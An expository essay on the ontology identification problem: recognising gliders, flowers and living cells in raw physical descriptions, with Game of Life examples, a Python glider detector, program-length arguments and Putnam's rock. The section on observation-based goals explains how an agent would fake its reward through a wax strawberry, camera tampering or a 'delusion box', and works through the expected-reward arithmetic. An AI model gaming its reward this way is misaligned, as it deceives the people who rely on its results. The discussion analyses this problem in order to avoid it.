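# Finding objects and agents in a low-level physical description: the ontology identification problem

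## What it takes to find a thing in a raw physical description

The ontology identification problem is how to make an agent's goal refer to the same things in the world, however the agent comes to represent that world. It belongs to the theory of artificial agents, but it rests on the more general puzzle of how to find objects in a physical description. Suppose a file records the complete state of a universe, either as the state of every particle or, in a simpler universe, as every bit of a grid. Someone wants to know how many living cells or people the universe contains. The file has all the data, but none of it is labeled as a cell or a person. Answering requires a method for getting a count from the data, and the laws of physics do not provide one.

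The puzzle is easiest to see in a universe small enough to print.

### The Game of Life and the glider

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs in steps on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. If exactly two of them are on, the cell keeps its state at the next step. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step, whatever it was before. Otherwise it is off. The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted in *Real Patterns* (1991) that this law is the whole physics of the Life world, and that anyone who applies it patiently can predict every later state without error.

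Some patterns of live cells vanish under the law, some stay as they are, and some travel. The simplest traveller is the glider, which has five live cells. Here it is over four steps, with `#` for a cell that is on:

```
time 0     time 1     time 2     time 3     time 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
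. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

The top cell at time 0 has only one live neighbour, so it turns off. The cell just below the middle of the row of three has three live neighbours, so it turns on. After four steps the original shape reappears one square to the right and one square down. In empty space, this cycle repeats forever.

At the level of cells, nothing has moved, because cells have fixed positions and only switch on and off. Of the five cells that are on at time 4, just one was on at time 0, and even that one was off at time 3. Dennett calls the step from this picture to talk of a single glider travelling southeast an "ontological shift", because only the new description has persisting objects and motion. The shift also occurs outside toy universes. Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Realism* compares gliders with people, whose bodies do not keep the same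 biological cells over time either.

### Ontologies, recognisers and coarse-grainings

An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. One ontology for the Game of Life consists of cells, each with a position and an on-or-off value. Another consists of gliders, each with a location and a direction of travel. A low-level description gives the full state of a system in its most basic terms, which for Life means the value of every cell.

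A recogniser is a function from low-level descriptions to statements about high-level things. A glider recogniser takes in a grid and returns statements such as "a glider is here". Part of this recogniser is easy to write down. *Ontology in the Game of Life* (Steinhart, 2012) lists the live cells around a centre (x, y), with y increasing upwards, as (x, y+1), (x+1, y), (x−1, y−1), (x, y−1) and (x+1, y−1). That is the shape at time 0 above, and the law of the game generates the other three shapes from it.

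Steinhart then rejects these coordinates as a definition of the glider, because they describe an arrangement at a single moment and a glider persists over time. The first of his seven proposals defines a glider as a bare region of space, and the last defines it as a causally connected process that runs through a repeating cycle of shapes. Five cells in a crowded patch can briefly form the right arrangement before their neighbours disrupt it at the next step. A recogniser that checks five cells in a single grid will report a glider there, but one that reads several successive grids can avoid this mistake.

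A coarse-graining is a map that merges many low-level states into one high-level state. For example, Steinhart counts two arrangements of live cells as the same shape if sliding one across the grid, without turning or flipping it, lands it exactly on the other. The glider at time 0 and the glider at time 4 therefore have the same shape, as does every other placement of that arrangement. A more drastic coarse-graining keeps only the number of gliders on the grid. Every recogniser produces a coarse-graining, since it merges all the grids for which it returns the same statements.

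Merging different grids into one description can lose details that matter for prediction. Two grids may each hold one glider in the same place, while one of them also has a stray block of live cells in the glider's path. A map that records only gliders treats the two as identical, even though they have different futures. This is why Dennett calls prediction at the level of gliders sketchy and risky, and adds clauses such as "provided nothing encroaches". People accept the risk because predicting this way can take vastly less computation. He imagines a Life pattern of about ten trillion cells that works as a computer and plays chess against itself. Someone who knows what the pattern is can predict its behaviour by working out white's best move, while anyone else has to compute trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Looking at the grid would not reveal the chess player, because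 with cells a millimetre wide the pattern would be three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see all of it would make out only a haze.

### Supervenience does not supply the function

In philosophical terms, gliders supervene on cells. One set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger whose copy of an El Greco matches the original molecule for molecule, and so must also match it in shape, weight and arrangement of colours. Similarly, two grids cannot hold different numbers of gliders unless they differ in at least one cell.

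The copy is still a forgery, though, because El Greco did not paint it, and inspecting its molecules cannot show that. Some properties depend on history. In the Game of Life, a lone live cell dies at the next step, leaving the grid as empty as if the cell had never existed. The grid's present state therefore does not determine whether it once held a live cell. A recogniser for such a property needs a record of the past among its inputs.

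Even where supervenience holds, it guarantees only that a function from physical descriptions to higher-level facts exists. For example, if identical grids always contain the same number of gliders, then each grid has exactly one glider count. This does not establish which function maps grids to counts or how to compute it. The encyclopedia's entry makes the general point that a supervenience claim describes a pattern of variation without specifying the nature of the dependence behind it.

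The claim narrows things down very little. The four-by-four grids printed above have sixteen cells and so 65,536 possible states. Any way of marking each state "yes" or "no" defines a property of such grids, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 properties, a number with 19,729 digits. All of them supervene on the cells. They include "contains a glider" and a vast number of properties that nobody would ever have a reason to name.

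### Program length

One way to distinguish "contains a glider" from the rest is by the length of its description. The program length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Take two strings of a million binary digits. One is 01 repeated half a million times, and a one-line program prints it. The other records a million tosses of a fair coin. It almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so a program that prints it has to store essentially the whole string.

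"Almost certainly" has an exact meaning here. There are 2ⁿ strings of n digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a translator from one language to another adds only a fixed number of bits.

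The same measure applies to functions. For a typical yes/no property of sixteen-cell grids, the shortest program is about 65,536 bits long, in effect a table with one entry per state. A program that checks for the glider's shapes is far shorter, and it barely gets longer as the grid grows. On Dennett's account, which rests on this idea, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every dot, whether or not anyone finds that description. We need a separate argument to show whether a short program is also more likely to be the right recogniser.

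### Goals about observations and goals about the world

A person can see a glider on a grid without writing down a function that recognises it, but a designer of artificial agents needs such a function. An agent with a goal chooses between actions by scoring the outcomes it predicts. If the goal concerns gliders, strawberries or diamonds, the score has to depend on how many of them each outcome contains, so the agent must include a recogniser for them.

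An obvious way around this is to define the goal in terms of what the agent observes, for example by rewarding it for camera images of strawberries. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, acknowledges that this is attractive because the set of possible sensor readings stays the same however much the agent revises its theory of the world, so the goal never loses its meaning. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, works this way and maximises the values that arrive on its reward channel. But de Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and the signals the agent receives are only a proxy for those changes.

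A camera is a coarse-graining of the world, and it merges states that the goal needs to distinguish. A plate with a strawberry on it and a plate with a good wax copy can produce the same image, so the presence of a strawberry does not supervene on the image, and no function of the image can recover it. A goal defined on images must give both plates the same score. If making a copy or tampering with the camera is easier than supplying a real strawberry, an agent that maximises the score will do that instead. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, requires a solution to be able to tell whether a plan puts a real strawberry on the plate, even when an equally complicated plan would put a fake there that no human would ever notice.

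The AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized this worry, as Bill Hibbard recounts in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box", a device that rewrites the agent's observations before they arrive, in a way the agent chooses as part of its action. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives probability p to the existence of a working box. If it uses the box, it can expect a reward of at least p, since a working box always delivers 1. If it doesn't, it can expect at most rp + (1 − p), where r is the average reward, less than 1, that it could earn without using the box in a world that has one. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.9, this threshold is about 0.91, and an agent that explores can become as sure as it likes that the box exists. Ring and Orseau argued that agents that pursue a goal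 defined on their observations, or try to predict their observations, would use the box too. Hibbard regards these arguments as formally written but not complete proofs.

His remedy is to compute the score from the agent's model of the world. He offers his dogs as an illustration: they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content on the strength of that belief, with no image of them in front of him. An agent of this kind first infers a model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then scores the history by

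u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over z, the possible histories of the model's internal states. If the goal is worth 1 when a glider is in a certain region and 0 otherwise, and the model puts the probability of a glider there at 0.7, the score is 0.7, whatever the camera shows. Doctoring the camera gains nothing, because the agent learned its model from its own actions as well as from its observations, and an accurate model will represent a doctored image as doctored. Hibbard demonstrates this in two small examples and does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

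The recogniser is part of the term u_q, which has to determine whether a history of the model's internal states contains a glider. Hibbard's approach removes the incentive to tamper with the camera, but the designer still has to write the recogniser.

### Three ways to lack a recogniser

A proposed recogniser may be the wrong function. In the Game of Life, a pattern called an eater destroys a glider in four steps. There is one glider before the collision and none afterwards, but two recognisers that agree on every ordinary grid can disagree about the steps in between. Which one is right depends partly on what the person who asked for gliders meant by the word, and the grid does not contain that information.

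Even with the right function written out, the agent must find the structures in its own model that the function refers to. A programmer who designs an ontology by hand can understand it and assign values to its states. De Blanc points out that an ontology the agent has learned from experience may make no sense to the programmer. A capable agent in a complicated world will have learned most of its model, and nobody will have labelled the parts. Hibbard proposes that designers supply specifications, such as descriptions, images or recordings, for the agent to match against structures in the model. He accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

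A recogniser that the agent has found and applied correctly can still stop working when the agent changes its theory. Life enthusiasts have built metacells, large blocks of ordinary cells that together behave like a single Life cell. Suppose an agent that has been counting gliders discovers that every "cell" in its world is a metacell. If it runs its old recogniser on the small cells, it will pick out any small gliders inside the metacells and miss the large ones that its goal was about. De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it computes from the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are no longer basic, and perhaps do not appear at all, the goal has no defined value until something connects the new states to the old ones.

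## Writing a recogniser by hand: gliders, flowers and living cells

Most of these difficulties don't arise when writing a recogniser for the Game of Life. The game's law takes a few sentences to state, the whole state of the world is available, and the author can decide that the cells are basic. A glider recogniser is among the easiest to write, but its author still has to make decisions that the law does not settle.

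### Matching the shape

The glider's cycle has four arrangements of live cells, and a glider can travel in four diagonal directions, so a recogniser has to accept sixteen patterns. These are all rotations or reflections of two shapes. In the cycle printed earlier, the arrangement at time 2 is the one at time 0 flipped across the diagonal along which the glider travels, and the arrangement at time 3 is the one at time 1 flipped the same way. According to LifeWiki's *Glider*, the name comes partly from this combination of a shift and a flip, which mathematicians call a glide reflection. A square grid has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a flip), and neither shape is itself symmetrical, so each gives eight patterns.

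The squares that are off matter too. Here is the shape at time 0 with the ring of squares around it:

```
? . . . ?
? . # . .
. . . # .
. # # # .
. . . . .
```

The seventeen dots are the squares that touch one of the glider's live cells, and all of them must be off. The three question marks touch no live cell, but a live cell in one of those squares can still destroy the glider. Suppose the one at the top right is on and every other square outside the glider is off. That cell dies at the next step, but it gives the off square diagonally below it a third live neighbour, so that square turns on and the glider gains a sixth cell. The glider then breaks up, and after eight steps the grid is empty. If the question mark at the top left is on instead, the stray cell dies and the glider carries on unharmed.

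A rule that checks 22 squares will therefore accept a pattern that is about to fall apart, while a rule that checks all 25 will briefly reject a perfectly healthy glider. The author has to pick one. This Python program uses the stricter rule:

```
from numpy import *
def gliders(g):
    for s in "010001111", "101011010":
        a = pad(array([*map(int, s)]).reshape(3, 3), 1)
        for k in range(8):
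            b = rot90(a if k < 4 else a.T, k)
            for y in range(len(g) - 4):
                for x in range(len(g[0]) - 4):
                    if (g[y:y+5, x:x+5] == b).all():
                        yield y, x
```

The two strings of digits encode the two shapes row by row. The program puts a ring of zeros around each shape, produces its eight rotations and flips, and slides each version across the grid. It returns every position where all 25 squares match.

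Without the optional spaces, the program has about 270 characters, or 2,200 bits at eight bits per character. The shapes account for only 18 of those bits, at one bit per square, and the rest is bookkeeping. By comparison, a table listing the answer for every five-by-five block has 2²⁵ entries, or about 33.5 million bits.

The exact figure depends on what the language provides, and this program uses a standard library for its rotations. Catagolue's *Glider (xq4_153)*, an entry in an online census of Life patterns, identifies the glider with a code of only seven characters, but software can use the code only if it has the conventions for reading it. Those conventions include a way to choose among equivalent patterns. According to a comment on Catagolue's *Lightweight spaceship (xq4_6frc)*, the census software tries all sixteen codes for that larger travelling pattern and keeps the one that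 comes first in sorted order.

### Following one glider through time

The program finds gliders in a single grid. To track a glider from one grid to the next, the author needs a second rule that links detections. A simple one takes each detected pattern, applies the law for one step as if the rest of the grid were empty, and looks for the result in the next grid. If it is there, the two detections belong to the same glider. Adding this rule might double the length of the program.

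The linking rule needs a minimum length, to exclude chance arrangements that last one step. But a rule that requires a full cycle of four steps misses a real glider that hits something after three. Whether a pattern is a glider also depends on the law of the game, not just the pattern's shape. LifeWiki's *Fake glider* describes patterns that match the glider in at least one phase but then evolve differently, because they occur in other cellular automata, which are grid worlds with different laws. One of them takes twelve steps to move one square diagonally.

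A glider one step away from a collision passes any test that uses only the grid's present and past states. Whether it should count depends on whether the author wants to know what is on the grid now or what will still be there later. In what LifeWiki calls a kickback reaction, two gliders collide and one comes out, travelling in the opposite direction to one of the originals. Under the linking rule, two gliders end and a new one begins, but someone watching the screen might say that one glider bounced.

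Some gliders are damaged and recover. LifeWiki's *Heisenburp device* describes patterns that detect a passing spaceship (any pattern that travels) without changing its path or timing. In some versions, the spaceship changes for a few steps and then evolves as if nothing had happened. A strict linking rule would count two spaceships, one before the damage and one after. The author could allow gaps of a few steps, but the rule might then link two different spaceships. The *Life Lexicon* describes a reaction in which a spaceship meets some gliders and seems to jump eleven squares in six steps. Effects in Life spread at most one square per step, so the spaceship that comes out must be a new one. A rule that allows gaps therefore also needs a speed limit, which takes more bits.

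If two gliders enter a crowded region and two leave it, the author may also want to know which of the incoming gliders each outgoing one is. The gliders are identical and no cell travels with them. Tracing causes may not help either, because both incoming gliders may have helped cause each outgoing one.

### Steinhart's construction

Steinhart's seven definitions work through many of these requirements in the language of sets. He starts with points in space and time, written (x, y, t), and attaches a 1 or a 0 to each to show whether it is on. He calls a set of live points at one moment a "distribution". His third proposal is a numbered list of distributions, which he rejects because the numbers are labels from outside, whereas the order of a glider's stages belongs to the glider itself. He therefore links the stages directly. If A, B, C, D and E are five successive stages, the glider is the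 chain

{(A, B), (B, C), (C, D), (D, E)}.

Nothing in the definition of a chain stops A and B from being a thousand squares or a thousand steps apart, so Steinhart adds conditions one at a time. Each pair must join one moment to the next, and the law of the game must turn the first member into the second. Finally, the stages must run through the glider's cycle of shapes. His finished glider is

(x, pow(P × P), K, pow T, pow φ, EXT(G, Φ)).

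x is the chain, and it must belong to the set named by each later entry. The members of these sets are, in order, sets of pairs of distributions, chains, sets of one-moment changes, sets of changes that follow the law φ, and lawful histories that start in one of the glider's shapes. G is the cycle of shapes, and Φ is the law applied to shapes instead of particular live points.

The definition is exact, but someone using it to count gliders would get the wrong number. A chain of 100 pairs contains 5,050 unbroken stretches, including the whole chain, and each one meets all the conditions. To count correctly, they would have to add a rule that only the longest chain counts as a glider. Steinhart also applies the law only to the glider's own live points, so the definition covers undisturbed flight but not collisions or repairs. Because he treats a rotated shape as a different shape, a glider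 heading in another direction needs a different G.

### Why a glider is not a fixed part of the grid

Engineers often divide a system into components, such as a thermostat and a room, each with its own state and each affecting the other. The grid can't be divided this way into a glider and its surroundings, as Biehl explains in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*. If it could, the recogniser would only have to read the state of one component.

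If the component is a fixed set of squares, the glider moves out of it. The alternative is a function that takes the whole grid and returns the current state of one particular glider, wherever it is. Biehl's counterexample is a grid with two gliders on the same diagonal, placed so that in seventeen steps the top-left glider will have the same shape and position that the bottom-right one has now. The top-left glider passes through both states, so a function meant to follow it has two candidates and can't determine which is correct from the grid alone. A record of earlier grids would resolve this, but only for someone who already knew which glider they were following when the record began.

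The component would also have to appear and disappear with the glider. Biehl points out that similar patterns in other systems can grow or replicate, and that living organisms and AI systems do too. He thinks mathematical theories in which the connections between systems change over time are a promising way to describe movement. Appearance, growth and replication need further research.

### What a glider can survive

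The cognitive scientist Randall Beer replaced some of the author's choices with a calculation. He treats the seventeen off squares as part of the glider because its live cells' next moves depend on them. The glider then has 22 squares, with 24 more immediately around it. Those 24 squares have 16,777,216 possible states, and Beer tried every one on both shapes. More than 99 percent destroy the glider at the next step. The rest fall into six classes, according to how they change it. In two classes the glider carries on exactly as in empty space. The others move it to a different point in its cycle or change its direction, and some turn it around completely.

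A shape that survives one step may not last much longer. For one of the shapes, in an otherwise empty grid, only about 3 percent of the surroundings it can survive for one step let it last beyond ten.

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, reached the same six classes without trying out surroundings. They describe the glider as a network of processes, each of which turns one square on or off or keeps it as it is, depending on the square's neighbours. Each result helps set up the conditions for other processes. The full network has 352 processes and 5,912 links, and it regenerates itself, apart from 32 processes that only deal with cells the glider leaves behind. The researchers recovered the sixteen patterns from this network, along with the disturbances that each can survive. They then counted the possible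 states of a patch of 78 squares, large enough to hold a glider and two layers of surroundings. A glider sits at the centre and persists in about 183 trillion of these states. In about 144,000 trillion others, roughly 785 times as many, a glider is at the centre but gone at the next step.

This analysis gives a principled way to decide where a glider's boundary lies and when the glider survives a disturbance. It implies that a glider that loses its shape for a few steps and then regains it has died and been replaced by a new one, which some people may not want to accept. By this standard, the known devices for turning gliders destroy the original and build a replacement. The analysis starts from a pattern that people had already picked out as interesting, so it does not explain how to find gliders.

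### Following a flower

There is no list of patterns for recognising living things like the sixteen for gliders. *Pointing to a Flower*, an essay on abstraction, imagines a garden simulated molecule by molecule. A user can draw a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program must then be able to list the particles inside that flower at any later time. The essay goes through several obvious definitions of the flower and gives a counterexample to each.

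We can't identify a flower over time by the molecules that were inside its boundary at the start, because it replaces most of them. Defining it as whatever is inside the original region fails as soon as the flower moves, just as defining a glider as a fixed set of squares fails when the glider moves.

Appearance is an unreliable way to identify a particular flower, because it changes as the flower blooms and wilts, and another flower nearby may look just like it. Defining a flower as an instance of a pattern that recurs in the data fails if the garden contains only one. A commenter on the essay thinks people do rely on recurring patterns, and can combine familiar ones. For example, someone who has never seen a rubber wine glass would recognise one immediately. This is a reasonable defence of recurring patterns as an account of how people recognise kinds of things, but it doesn't help to tell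 two similar flowers apart.

The remaining definitions use more physics and biology. A program could follow a connected region of high density, which works in air but fails when someone puts the flower in a bucket of water. Or it could look for membranes that contain the right DNA. This can fail under expansion microscopy, which enlarges a specimen so that its fine structure is easier to see. The cells may burst in the process, but it is still the same flower. This definition also can't tell two clones apart, and it is useless for anything that isn't alive.

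Another commenter suggested that neural networks trained on images had come close to solving the problem. The reply was that such a network can recognise a flower but can't tell apart two flowers that look the same. Recognising a kind of thing and following an individual are separate tasks, and the glider program uses the window for the first and the linking rule for the second. An agent needs only the first to grow as many flowers as possible, but it needs both to keep one particular flower alive.

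The essay itself proposes looking for the boundary that lets the least information about the flower's inner structure reach distant things. This idea belongs with automatic methods of finding objects.

### Cells and the boundaries they make

Most of the same definitions also fail for a living cell. It replaces its molecules, and many cells move. It changes shape when it divides, and the two resulting cells may look identical. Density does little to distinguish cells in tissue, where they press against one another and consist largely of water. Testing for DNA misses mature human red blood cells, which have lost their nucleus.

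The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a definition based on what a cell does, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-producing". *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* divides this into two conditions: the system's processes produce components that keep those same processes going, and the system builds and maintains its own boundary. In a cell, reactions inside the membrane make the membrane's molecules, and the membrane keeps the reactions together. As *Biological Organisation and Viability* notes, this describes a cell's organisation without specifying which molecules it is made of, so a cell still fits the definition when its molecules are replaced. It also still fits when it moves or changes shape.

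Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, sets out a test that Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published in 1974. In simplified form, it asks six questions, and the answer to each must be yes:

1. Does the thing have an identifiable boundary?
2. Does it have components?
3. Do the relations between the components explain what it does?
4. Do the components of the boundary form it through their own interactions?
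5. Do the thing's own processes produce those components?
6. Do they also produce the other components, except for permanent ones that help to produce the rest?

A soap bubble passes the fourth question, because soap molecules hold the film together, but fails the fifth, because it doesn't make soap. A virus also fails the fifth, since the cell it infects makes its protein coat, while a bacterium passes all six.

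This test alone isn't enough to count the cells in a file of particle positions. The first question assumes that somebody has already picked out a candidate and found its boundary, and the fifth requires tracing chemical reactions through the file over time. No one has written the test as a program that runs on particles, so there is no bit count to compare with the glider's. The definition also doesn't determine whether, when one self-maintaining network divides into two, the original cell is one of them, both or neither.

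Mature red blood cells are a problem here too, because they have no nucleus or machinery for making proteins and so can't replace their own components. On a strict reading they fail the last question, yet they are the most numerous cells in the human body, and anyone who asked for a cell count would expect it to include them.

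## Why a recogniser must be simple

People who write recognisers by hand keep them fairly short, if only because long ones are tedious to write. An automatic search would not favour short recognisers unless it were designed to. Without that preference, it could run into a problem that the philosopher Hilary Putnam described in 1988, in an argument about minds and computers. If any function from physical states to high-level states is acceptable, a rock can count as almost anything.

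### Putnam's rock

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. A traffic light that cycles through green, amber and red is an example. A physical system implements an automaton if some map from the system's physical states to the automaton's states gives a state that follows the automaton's rule as the system changes. Such a map is a recogniser for the automaton's states.

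Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one that isn't sealed off from its surroundings, implements every finite automaton that takes no input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, works through Putnam's example. The system can be a rock, observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The automaton alternates between two states, A and B, changing state every minute, so it should go through ABABABA.

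The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from outside keep disturbing it. Putnam therefore gathers all the exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute and calls the collection s1. He does the same for the other six minutes, and no exact state falls into two collections. He then merges s1, s3, s5 and s7 into one large state, a, and merges s2, s4 and s6 into another, b:

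```
minute        1    2    3    4    5    6    7
rock          s1   s2   s3   s4   s5   s6   s7
merged        a    b    a    b    a    b    a
automaton     A    B    A    B    A    B    A
```

If a stands for A and b stands for B, the rock implements the automaton. The same method works for any other automaton. For one that cycles through A, C and B, Putnam would merge s1, s4 and s7 to stand for A, s2 and s5 for C, and s3 and s6 for B. An automaton with more states only requires dividing the time into shorter intervals.

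A Game of Life grid of fixed size is also a finite automaton, with one state for each arrangement of its cells. So under some map, the rock counts as a grid full of gliders. An agent free to choose its own map could meet a goal of making a million gliders by redescribing the rock.

Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind means implementing the right automaton. If rocks implement every automaton, that view implies that rocks have minds. John Searle made a similar claim less formally, saying that the molecules in his wall could be running the word processor WordStar. One response is to accept the permissive maps and drop the view about minds. Schweizer (2019) does this in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, arguing that a bucket of water may implement the same program as a brain but has none of the abilities that a theory of mind is supposed to explain. This may solve the problem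 for the science of the mind, but it doesn't help someone who wants to count gliders, because they need a rule that excludes the bucket.

Merging scattered states can't by itself be the mistake in defining a and b, though both look contrived. Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that physicists merge scattered states when they talk about a rock's thermal energy, which is the same for vast numbers of unrelated arrangements of atoms. The glider program does this too, since it merges sixteen patterns at every position on the grid.

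### The clock and the dial

Chalmers's first reply concerns what the rock would have done in other circumstances, not the merging. The rock moved from a to b on one occasion, in one environment. If a passing lorry had shaken the ground at 12:03, the rock would have entered a state outside the seven collections, which Putnam's map doesn't cover. An automaton can also have states it never visits on a particular run. Suppose the machine has two more states, C and D, which alternate with each other. Putnam's map doesn't link any physical state to C, so it doesn't determine what the rock would do if it were in C. Chalmers concludes that the rock matches one run of the automaton but not the automaton's structure. Sprevak compares this with an adding machine, which must be able to give the right answer to sums nobody has entered.

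On this account, a genuine map must support counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened. For every rule of the automaton, if the physical system were in a state that maps to the rule's first term, it would reliably move to a state that maps to the second.

Chalmers then proves that this requirement excludes very little. He imagines a system that contains a clock, which reliably passes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. A rock with a wristwatch attached and some movable marker would qualify. For the four-state automaton, the map can be a table:

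```
              clock 1   clock 2   clock 3   clock 4   ...
dial at 1        A         B         A         B
dial at 2        C         D         C         D
```

The dial stays at 1 throughout the actual run, so the system goes through the top row. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone through the bottom row, as the automaton's rules require. Every entry leads to the right successor, so every counterfactual holds. An automaton with more unvisited states needs more dial positions. If the clock stopped, the last column would have no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of states, and he thinks most continuous systems probably contain one. Every system with such a clock and a dial therefore implements every finite automaton that takes no input.

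Chalmers attributes the problem to the automata. Without input, each state has exactly one successor, so the machine is a few chains of states that end in loops. Input allows branching, but it doesn't solve the problem. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it implements the prime tester, because the record determines which state the prime tester would be in. Chalmers finds this result "quite counterintuitive" but accepts it.

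### Machines with parts

His remedy is to describe machines in finer detail. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, the state is a list of components, each with its own rule for how its next value depends on the components' current values. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system. The Life grid fits this description well, with its cells as the components.

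This rules out the clock and dial. A map for a Life grid now has to work cell by cell. If someone changed only the region that stands for one cell, the next step would have to follow the rules of the game.

A cheat is still possible in principle. Every region could keep a record of the whole system's history, and the map could then assign each cell the state it ought to have, based on that record. Chalmers calculates how quickly such a system would grow if it had only three components. At each step, every region has to store the records of all three, so the system triples in size. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. He concludes that no realistic system could implement a complicated automaton in this way.

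Even so, he thinks the giant system shouldn't count. He suggests also requiring a uniform mechanism, rather than a long list of special cases, to underlie each of the automaton's transitions, but leaves the details to others.

Sprevak argues that the requirement of separate regions is both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because radio signals at different frequencies can carry different components through the same space, and ordinary computers move data in memory while a program runs. Two gliders can also cross the same squares at different times. To show that the requirement is too loose, he picks adjacent regions inside a rock, applies Putnam's construction to each, and treats their shared borders as inputs and outputs. He says it isn't hard to make this construction support counterfactuals, but he doesn't do it, and Chalmers's calculation suggests that it may be very hard.

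A weaker problem remains even if Chalmers is right about rocks. Shagrir argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to block Putnam's result still allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. Causal structure may rule out some readings of a system but still leave more than one.

### The waterfall that plays chess

Chalmers decided against objecting that Putnam's merged states are unnatural. He reasoned that whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and there doesn't seem to be an objective line between natural and unnatural states. Others have since tried to draw such a line by measuring how complicated the map is.

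The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the example of a waterfall whose physics carries each of n starting states to a different final state. Suppose the starting states are numbered from 1 to n, and we choose any rearrangement of those numbers. The final states can always be numbered so that the waterfall carries out that rearrangement. The rearrangement could encode a chess program, in which case the waterfall plays chess under that numbering.

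In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson points out that to choose a chess move using a waterfall, someone would have to convert the position on the board into a starting state, let the water fall, and convert the final state into a move. He conjectures that for any program that plays chess with the waterfall's help, there is an equally good one that doesn't use the waterfall and needs similar time and memory. If he is right, the conversions perform all the computation needed to choose the move.

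Aaronson has no proof of this, but he points to a similar case in his own field. Computer scientists compare the difficulty of two problems by translating one into the other. If the translator can solve the first problem by itself, the comparison is uninformative, because the translator can ignore the second problem. They therefore require a translator that is weaker than the problems it connects. By the same standard, calling a waterfall a chess player is meaningful only if the translator is too weak to play chess by itself.

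*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* (Manheim, 2024) replaces Putnam's rock with a list of whole numbers, matching step 1 of any computation to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2, and so on. The list serves as well as the rock does, and nobody can write out the correspondence without first running the computation somewhere else. *caio petroncini's shortform* turns this into a test of whether a map is genuine, which is that someone could state the map before running the computation. An engineer can describe what a processor looks like when it has finished a program without knowing what the program does, but to describe the corresponding state of a rock, they would have to know the answer already.

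A commenter objected to Manheim's word "refuting", arguing that the argument gives a criterion for excluding some readings, but that the general problem of how to interpret a physical system as a computation is still unsolved. That seems fair, though excluding the worst readings still helps someone choose a recogniser.

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) keeps the condition that the map must support counterfactuals, then ranks rival maps by program length. This offers the kind of objective standard that Chalmers could not find, provided that program length is objective enough.

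### Counting the bits

A short counting argument shows why program length is a good thing to measure. Let x be a low-level description and y a report about it. Write K(y given x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it has x as input. If a recogniser f returns y when applied to x, then f is itself such a program, apart from a few bits of packaging. So

length of f ≥ K(y given x) − c,

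where c is a small constant. A recogniser can be short only if the description already contains most of what the report says, in a form that a short program can extract.

Suppose 1,000 grids of 64 by 64 cells each contain one glider, placed at random, with every other cell off. To keep the numbers round, the edges wrap, so a glider that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Recording the glider's position takes 12 bits, because there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible positions, and recording which of its sixteen possible patterns it is in takes another 4. The report on each grid is therefore 16 bits long, and the full report is 16,000 bits.

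The glider program printed earlier needs two small changes for this job. It has to handle the wrapped edges and output which of the sixteen patterns it found. With these changes it is about 2,400 bits long, and it would be the same length for a million grids.

Now suppose someone wants to extract the same report from 1,000 grids of noise, in which each cell records a coin toss unrelated to the gliders. A recogniser can still produce the report from the noise, for example by storing the whole report and printing it, but this takes about 16,000 bits. Could a shorter recogniser work by coincidence?

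Fewer than 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ programs save more than k bits, and each turns the noise into at most one of the 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ equally likely reports. The chance that any of these programs produces the right report is therefore less than 2⁻ᵏ. For a saving of 20 bits, this is less than one in a million. To do as well as the glider program, a recogniser for the noise would have to save 13,600 bits, and the chance of that is less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. A longer or cleverer search would not improve these odds, because the count already includes every short program.

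When a short program produces a long, varied and correct report, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. This argument was missing from the earlier discussion of program length.

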